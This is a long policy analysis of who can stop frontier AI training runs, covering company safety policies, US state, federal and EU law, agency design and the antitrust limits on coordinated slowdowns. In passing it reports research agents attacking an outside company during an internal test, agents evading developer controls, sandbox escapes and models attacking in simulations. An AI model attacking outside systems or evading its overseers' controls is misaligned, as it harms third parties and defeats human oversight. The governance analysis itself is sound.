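Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what development may follow. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Normally, neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the decision.

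The exception is when a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's models would add little to the danger other developers create anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report that makes this argument. The extra check makes sense here because a company that argues this way may be about to accept a risk it would otherwise consider too high. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not before each run, so a six-week run could start and finish between two of them. The officer also approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy does not define "relevant".

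The policy contains one promise to hold back training. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then delay development until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, how large the lead is and whether the argument is strong. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

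OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the framework explicitly rules out deployment but only implies that development should stop. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* gave the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, and let the board reverse it. That edition also required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The training guidelines of September 2026 would add a veto for each senior leader who reviews a run.

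The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for the purposes of European Union law. Its oversight could affect what OpenAI sells in Europe, but the directors seem unlikely to stop a training run in an American data centre.

Google DeepMind assigns this decision to internal councils. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework has called for a review of the safety case before the company releases a risky model publicly and, if the model could greatly accelerate AI research, before the company uses it internally on a large scale. Neither review takes place at the start of training.

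All of these people work for the company or sit on its boards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a stronger arrangement for a single national AI project, in which Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what existing systems may do. Lawmakers could place a similar board over each private developer. The chief executive must not be able to take away its members' pay or jobs, or they would be little more independent than the Responsible Scaling Officer.

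### What the state and European laws reach

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state. Nobody in the state government can order a developer to stop a run. But a developer that promised in its framework not to train without certain safeguards could be fined for breaking that promise.

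Companies can limit this exposure by choosing what goes into the document. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He thinks this means one submission is for the law and the other is "for real". OpenAI similarly says openly that its governance framework is meant to meet the legal baseline, while its Preparedness Framework can go further. Separating the documents is a reasonable choice, since a company that risks a fine for missing an ambitious goal will set easier ones, but it means the state can enforce only the less ambitious document.

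The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach more closely and relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. In his June essay, Amodei classifies both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation and argues that transparency is no longer enough.

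California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had private bodies certify models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. A developer denied one could still have trained or released its model, but at greater legal risk.

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws on release. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if it finds that the model poses a serious risk. Whether the Act covers a model that is not yet on the market is disputed. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and tests before a product reaches the market generally fall outside the Act. The Act's exemption for research, testing and development before that point supports his view. But under the Act, developers are also expected to manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life, which the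 Commission's guidelines treat as starting with the large pretraining run.

The two readings can be partly reconciled. A developer may have duties during training if it intends to sell the model in Europe, but none if it is training the model purely for research. OpenAI did not plan to release the research models that attacked Hugging Face, so they would probably have been exempt. On the broader reading, the developer would have to assess and reduce the risk, but the Commission's clearest powers would still concern the market.

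| Law | Status | What authorities can do about a release | What they can do about a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Seek the same fines if the developer breaks its own published rules on training |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Much the same as in California |
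| California SB 813, as introduced | Bill of 2025 | Leave the developer without a certificate that helps in court | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model; impose fines | Disputed |

A $1 million fine is 0.1% of the $1 billion research budget that Anthropic's framework uses to identify a large developer. It might embarrass such a company but would not by itself make a frontier training run unprofitable.

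### The federal government

The US government has shown that it can block a model's release without a law written for that purpose. In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to temporarily keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu called this an awkward use of the law. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government now had the power and willingness to stop a frontier model.

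Export law is poorly suited to controlling training, though, because it governs who receives a technology. A company that trains a model in the United States and gives only American staff access to it may not be exporting anything.

The Trump administration has otherwise preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable and gives the government no power over a training run. Trump also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, 2026).

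By early December, Congress had considered several bills but had passed none that would change this:

- Lieu's bill of July 2026 would require companies to report incidents and would set up a formal response to them, ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar a developer from deploying an advanced model unless it took part in a federal testing programme.
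- The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligent AI outright, so no official could permit it.

Lieu's bill would give the government some control over a training run that had gone wrong, but it is triggered by incidents and would do little to stop a dangerous run from starting.

The outlook may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Trump could still veto a bill, as *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (Punto Informatico) notes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so a law letting officials stop training would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

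### From blocking a release to blocking a run

Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would let the government block deployment but not training. It would exempt a start-up that trained a model using 10²⁶ operations but stayed under the limits for AI revenue ($500 million) and research spending ($1 billion), however capable the model was. Anthropic accepts that lawmakers may eventually need to add a threshold based on capabilities.

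Under one approach in the framework, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, hired an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that the developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, prevent the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

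A developer under such an order could presumably still train its next model and use it internally. The order would protect customers and the public from some misuse, but it would do much less about recursive self-improvement, which can happen without customers. Lawfare makes the same objection to policies that focus on deployment, because some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally.

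Amodei's November principles would close this gap by letting a government agency block training and internal use as well. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a run when a model was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. He considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. He also notes that Amodei's capability thresholds, unlike caps on computing power, would not directly reduce demand for chips. Chipmakers may therefore oppose Amodei's plan less.

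OpenAI's principles of the same day name no enforcer. Its proposals had the same gap in 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence* said that decisions about the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight and that people around the world should democratically set the limits. The company admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026, it was still relying on standards shared between companies.

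Shared standards constrain only the companies that adopt them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while its rivals were calling for a slower pace. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law because one company outside the rules could endanger the public even if the others behaved well.

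### Permission in advance or a power to object

Parekh's comparison with a licence leaves open whether a developer that has submitted its risk assessment must wait for an answer before training, and Amodei's principles do not settle this either. A licensed activity cannot begin until the authorities agree, whereas an activity they only have the power to block can begin unless they object.

In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. It needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. A similar AI law would let training start unless the regulator objected, and would require permission for release.

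The comparison is less reassuring for the most capable models, because a drug trial mainly endangers people who agreed to take part, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an internal test. A better rule might let most runs start after a short notice period but require permission for any run that the developer expects to cross a capability threshold. Developers would have to share their forecasts, and the agency would need to penalise those whose forecasts were repeatedly too low.

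Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has suggested that assessors examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of relying on a single gate. She told Axios that assessors testing a model before release would be under pressure to finish quickly and might rush. Regular assessments would cover models that a company never releases, and a developer could not hurry the assessor by announcing a launch date. But a six-week run could begin and end between two quarterly assessments, so regular checks would need to come with a power to stop a run in progress.

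### If the agency misses its deadline

OpenAI's federal plan of June 2026 would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes, such a requirement has force only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up.

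The same problem would be worse for training, because there are more runs than releases. Suppose one team of examiners can review six runs a year. If five frontier companies each began four large runs a year, the agency would need four teams to do the 20 reviews. If the law counted every substantial round of reinforcement learning as a separate run, and each company had 20 of these a year, the agency would need 17 teams to do the 100 reviews, and with only four it would miss most of its deadlines.

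If the law allowed a training run whenever the agency failed to respond, most of those runs would go ahead without a proper review, and a government that disliked the law could weaken it by cutting the agency's budget. If the law instead forbade the run, the same government could stop a company's training by doing nothing, without ever having to give a reason that a court could examine.

A compromise would let the agency extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. If the agency still hadn't decided by then, a low-risk run could begin, but a run near a capability threshold would have to wait until a court ordered the agency to decide. This would keep the riskiest runs from starting just because the agency missed its deadline, though it would still depend on lawmakers funding enough examiners.

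### Appeals and emergency orders

Anthropic's June framework offers several ways to limit the agency. In one version, the agency could not impose anything itself and would have to sue. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could issue a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers would also have a fast way to challenge the agency.

These limits would need changes for training. A run may last six weeks, and even a fast lawsuit could take longer. If the run continues during the case, the agency may win only after the model is finished. If the run stops, the developer may lose months because of a mistaken order. The court should therefore decide quickly whether the order stays in force during the appeal, and leave the harder question of whether the agency was right for later.

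Suppose a mistaken stop would cost the developer $500 million, and continuing a dangerous run could cause $100 billion in damage. Stopping is worth its cost if the chance of that damage is above

$500 million / $100 billion = 0.5%

More likely than not is far too high a standard for a judge deciding whether to stop a training run, because even a small chance of a severe disaster can justify stopping it. But an agency could use the same reasoning to stop almost any run by assuming a large enough disaster. It should therefore have to support its estimates of both probability and severity with specific evidence, such as a failed containment test.

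Another option in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and let it respond only to violations, such as a missing report or an outside finding of significant danger. This would make political misuse harder, but it would leave much of the decision to the evaluator. Suppose a qualified evaluator with good access found the risk low, and a government institute then found that the model carried out attacks in simulations, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with GPT-6 Astra. The agency might have no grounds to act.

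Emergency powers also depend on someone telling the agency about the emergency. Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition of one might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody and seems to have done limited damage, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had copied a model's weights, or had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

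A company's own monitors will probably notice an escape sooner than any agency would. So it seems sensible to require the developer to stop the run after a serious alert and to give the agency a say in the restart, when there is time to examine the evidence. In August, for example, an outside body could have reviewed OpenAI's evidence during the ten days between when the company announced the hold and when it restarted its largest run.

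### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress gave a federal agency this power, it would also have to decide whether states could set stricter rules. A federal floor would require every developer to meet the national standard but let states demand more. A federal ceiling would pre-empt stricter state rules, meaning that federal law would displace them.

If a federal agency allowed a run but California's rules required stronger containment, the outcome would depend on whether the federal standard was a ceiling or a floor. If it was a ceiling, federal permission would be enough. If it was a floor, California could try to enforce its rule against a company based there. But the company might move the run to a data centre in Texas, and California would then have to defend its authority over work done elsewhere.

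Anthropic's position on pre-emption has become more favourable to states. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed pre-emption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own proposal. Even then, federal law would displace state rules only in specific areas, such as tests for catastrophic risk and the licensing of evaluators. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. thezvi agrees on frontier safety but would allow more pre-emption on matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

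In late 2025 Trump signed an order intended to curtail state AI laws, but states continued to pass them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also argues against a "50-state patchwork", but only for AI at roughly the capability of the time, and it treats superintelligence separately.

A national ceiling has an advantage for training, because one run can involve staff and data centres in several states, and a developer cannot easily follow incompatible rules about the same model. But under a ceiling, a weak federal agency could mean that nobody is able to stop a dangerous run. A floor seems better until a federal agency has shown that it can do the job. Congress could reduce conflicts between state rules by having states accept a common set of evidence, even if they disagree about how much of it is enough.

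### Capture, political misuse and lack of expertise

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

Even if small developers are exempt, the largest companies could shape the thresholds. They would know the most about the technology, and the agency would probably recruit from them. A company could recommend in good faith a threshold that suited its own design and obstructed a competitor's. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would hold equally capable models to the same standard and could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Publishing the reasons for each threshold would also help, because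 challengers could dispute them before reaching the frontier.

The agency's power to stop training would also affect first the companies that are supposed to benefit from regulatory capture. If the agency blocked Anthropic's next run, competitors below the threshold could catch up. This makes it less likely that Anthropic wants the law only to protect itself, though an incumbent that expected to pass every review could still gain an advantage.

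Political misuse is the more serious objection. A government could threaten to stop a company's research because it disliked the company's politics or chief executive. Thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes a commentator from the Abundance Institute who warns that the power to approve models in advance would be "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". Lawfare suggests that getting through the existing ad hoc process might depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety, given the reported clashes between Anthropic and the government.

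But this is also an argument for a proper law. The government has already blocked a release under an export law, so companies can face interference even if no formal power is created. A law could require written reasons, equal treatment and a quick appeal, and Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Le Pogam's complaint is therefore too strong as a description of Anthropic's proposals as a whole, but it is a fair warning about the next stage, because an official who can block training can do a company more damage than one who can delay a product. Congress could reduce the danger by making the new process the only way to block a model on safety grounds. Otherwise an administration that lost in court could go back to the export law.

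The remaining objection is that officials do not know enough. Amodei acknowledges in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people may not understand a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, he thought these problems were good reasons to ask only for transparency. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

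His reply is more convincing for release than for training, because during training examiners have no finished model to test. Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Even so, the agency would sometimes stop a safe run or allow a dangerous one. It would probably do better to start with clear violations, such as failed containment or missing evidence, before judging close cases about capability.

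Waiting for a perfect agency is also risky. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicts that governments will eventually try to pace AI, as faster progress and repeated incidents alarm them. If nobody has worked out a mechanism by then, he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed one. The Commerce Department's use of an export law suggests how that might happen.

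## Can competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Until a government sets a common rule, developers could try to agree on one themselves. A company that waits alone bears the disadvantages of the delay, while everyone shares the extra safety, so many developers would rather wait together. But agreements between rivals to hold back their products are highly suspect under competition law.

### Why a company may refuse to wait alone

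Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep training or wait three months for safety work. If they make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one waits, it earns $4 billion and the other $16 billion. A serious accident would cost each company $40 billion, whichever caused it, because customers and governments would turn against both. Each company that keeps training adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident. The table shows each company's expected earnings, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of an accident.

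| | B waits | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A trains | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A is $2 billion better off if it trains, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both train and end up with $2 billion each. Each would have had $10 billion if both had waited. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that binds both and still refuse to wait alone.

A penalty of more than $2 billion for training would change the decision if it were certain to be imposed. If examiners caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation under the California and New York laws, would not change the decision.

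Verification can deter cheating even without a fine. Suppose the gains and losses build up evenly over 12 weeks, and B resumes training as soon as it learns that A has. If A cheats in the first week and B finds out at the end of it, A earns $1 billion that week and about $1.8 billion over the other 11, compared with $10 billion if it had waited. But if A cheats in the last week, B has no time to respond. Verification alone therefore works better when the companies expect to face more waits together.

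In this example, a company would wait alone if it thought its own training added more than 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident, because its expected loss would exceed the $6 billion it gained by training. A company may also come to lose more by waiting alone. Rodriguez (2026) argues that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but could fall several months behind if AI did all of a competitor's research. If the company that waited alone in the example earned only $2 billion and its competitor earned $18 billion, the penalty needed to deter training would double.

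Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disputes the premise. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. If so, the company that caused an accident would bear most of the losses, and the dilemma would largely disappear. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test.

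### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies' own safety rules show the same pressure. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that adjusting its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause somewhat stricter than Rodriguez's summary of it, a warning that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does.

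These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in one step. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could let a second company lower its safeguards, and a third could then cite the second to justify lowering its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, and it had revised the policy several times by July without restoring the pledge. It retained a narrower promise to delay a model that could automate AI research, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead. If two companies with this policy were equally advanced, neither would have to delay, even though each would then feel the most pressure to continue.

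A company can still do more than its policy requires. Amodei describes Anthropic's November steps, which include the delayed pretraining run and the 14-day wait, as voluntary and unilateral. He also thinks good practices spread without any agreement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

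In the example above, a hiring advantage worth more than $2 billion would be enough to make a company wait. Hiring advantages seem a realistic way to get other companies to adopt evaluations or better security, but a less reliable way to get them to adopt long delays, which cost more. thezvi adds that Anthropic's approach encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could encourage better practices while in second place.

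### Where Google, Meta and xAI stand

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed versions of Amodei's September proposal within hours. Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, had already signed the July letter, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

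Google DeepMind joined safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The talks appear to have concerned safety cooperation, not a broader slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Although Google supported pacing in principle, it went on to release four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before 18 November.

Zuckerberg responded to Amodei without endorsing him. He distinguished giving up on building better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until their makers can control the safety risks. The second is close to the release rule that Elon Musk, who runs xAI (also called SpaceXAI), described in September.

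All three companies signed the White House accord of 29 September. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout. It contains a request that companies monitor capabilities during training, but no deadlines and no request to slow down. A company can therefore support the accord without making the choice in the example.

### US law on slowing down together

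Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever benefits the companies claim. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm to competition.

An agreement between companies to limit output usually falls under the stricter rule if it has no other joint purpose. The law firm Holland & Knight says a court could see a pacing agreement as one of these, because it would limit the quantity, quality or pace of what the companies produce. In that case, the firm thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement.

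In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The Society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Supporters of pacing make an argument similar to the Society's when they say that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous.

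One antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents agencies from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind. The expert also worries that an exception for safety would invite exceptions for many other social goals.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view. Clubic reports that he argues agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks they fall under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that companies reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. If two developers tested each other's models, for example, they might agree not to train on what they learned.

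Lawrence's argument seems strong for a restriction of that kind but is weaker for a general limit on training, which is hard to present as a minor part of another project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

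### The lawsuits

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that the slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers. If they win, the companies could owe three times the subscribers' losses.

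The subscribers accept that each company may lawfully slow down on its own, so they have to show that an agreement existed. Their main evidence is that the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's essay the day he published it, and they also cite the July letter. Public support for a proposal is not necessarily a promise to carry it out, and the companies' later releases make an agreement to slow down less likely. Private records might contain more evidence, since OpenAI says it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

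The July letter is weaker evidence because it asked the US government to act. The subscribers do not object to companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

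Another lawsuit seeks nearly the opposite. On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they won, the companies would have to wait together under a court order and would not need an agreement.

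### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU's internal market. Its examples include agreements to limit production, technical development or investment, and a cap on training could limit all three. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves enough competition in place.

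Huijts thinks companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and don't make it harder for others to enter the market or grow. He sees more risk in coordination that limits output or protects established companies. A US exemption would not bind the European Commission, so the EU could still ban an agreement that American authorities had approved.

The European Commission has fined several carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fine at about $1 billion. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing on a safety standard that none of them may exceed, so a common standard should be a minimum.

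### Shared standards and speed limits

One way to tell a safety standard from a speed limit is to ask whether a company with better safeguards may go faster. Suppose companies A and B agree that each will pause training of any model with a certain hacking ability until its monitors catch 99% of deliberately planted violations. If A meets that standard in two weeks and B takes two months, A can resume first. They still compete, and A's safety work gives it an advantage. If they instead agree that neither will train before March, A has to wait as long as B even if its monitoring is better.

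The first agreement has a much better chance in court, although Holland & Knight expects antitrust scrutiny of any coordination on the pace or nature of development. But if both companies knew it would be a year before any monitor could catch 99% of violations, their agreement would have much the same effect as a one-year pause, even though it only set a standard. They would be safer legally if they could show the technical reasons for choosing 99%.

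Cooperation on safety can also create antitrust problems by shutting others out. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that searches critical infrastructure for security flaws, gives its members exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that this exclusive access could violate Section 1. Companies that write a common standard could likewise exclude a competitor by requiring tests that only they can run.

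### Existing protection for joint research

US law already gives some protection to competitors that do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, successful plaintiffs can usually recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. Anthropic and OpenAI could develop better monitoring tools together under this law.

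Competing developers could not rely on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to limit each other's training. The Act's protections generally exclude agreements that restrict what participants research outside their joint venture, except where they need the restriction to keep information confidential. A later amendment extends protections to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

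Companies also lack general guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law and Economics proposed protecting research collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 25%. That would help smaller developers, but the leading companies' combined share would almost certainly exceed the limit.

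### The proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies as long as they stay within stated limits. The proposals differ mainly in whether they would protect only the exchange of safety information or also an agreement to slow down:

- Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
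- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added this to the annual defence bill.
- The antitrust agencies could explain in a policy statement which kinds of AI safety cooperation they would leave alone.
- A group of companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan.

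The Banks–Schiff proposal would help OpenAI warn Anthropic about a new way for agents to escape a sandbox, but it would not protect an agreement between them to stop training until they had fixed the problem. A policy statement from the antitrust agencies would probably have similar limits if it followed their 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack, but not competitors' output or strategic plans.

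Guidance also binds only the agencies' own enforcement. Judges may find it persuasive, but subscribers could still sue. Only Congress could fully protect companies from private lawsuits under federal antitrust law.

Officials have little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety and security is already legal. The current head of the antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, invited frontier developers to bring him their concerns. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance.

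OpenAI says it needs no antitrust exemption for its current safety talks. Sam Altman wrote that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei's statement that some forms of coordination need government support is consistent with this, because he was also proposing limits on the rate of progress. The officials who say existing law is sufficient are mostly talking about safety cooperation, and they have not shown that the law would allow developers to agree on such limits.

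### A private agreement, a common auditor or a legal duty

The assurance that makes a company willing to wait can also create the legal risk. In the example, A will wait only if it can count on B to wait too, and an antitrust court would look for a promise from B to do so. The table compares five ways to provide some assurance. The risk levels are rough because courts have had little chance to consider such agreements.

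| Arrangement | Assurance about the competitor | Main antitrust problem | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private speed limit | It has promised to wait | An agreement to limit output or innovation | High |
| Private safety standard | It has promised to meet the same minimum | The standard hides a speed limit or excludes newcomers | Moderate |
| Common auditor; each company decides alone | The auditor publishes whether it met the standard | The auditor passes on confidential plans | Fairly low |
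| Common auditor that can stop every company | It must stop when the auditor says so | The separate contracts add up to one agreement | High without legal authority |
| Legal duty | It faces the same penalty | Little, if the law itself sets the limit | Low |

Sharing an auditor carries little legal risk if each company hires it independently and decides for itself how to respond to its findings. The auditor should not tell one company when another plans to train. This gives companies less assurance than a promise to slow down, but a company could still see if a competitor failed a safety test and kept training.

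The single auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe would go much further, because it would decide when every developer could resume. Competitors do not avoid antitrust law by making their agreement through a third party. If each developer signed up because it knew the others had, a court could treat the auditor as their means of coordinating. A business review letter would reduce the risk of action by the Justice Department, but not the risk of private or European action.

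A legal duty largely avoids this problem because each company would be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise to its competitors. The law could also impose the large penalties that the example requires. It would have to state the limit or have a public agency set it. If Congress merely told the companies to agree on a limit, they would still need an exemption.

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not come close to limiting the pace of AI development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The reported changes would help a regulator see whether companies were using AI to speed up their research, but they do not include a power to make the companies slow down.

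## Could the same conditions bind developers in different countries?

Congress could set conditions that Anthropic and Google must both meet before they train, but it could not set them for DeepSeek or Alibaba in China. To bind developers in both countries, the two governments would have to agree on a threshold and on what a developer must prove. Each would also have to check that the other was keeping to the agreement, and respond if it wasn't. The EU's AI Act is no substitute for such an agreement, since it applies to foreign developers mainly through what they sell in Europe.

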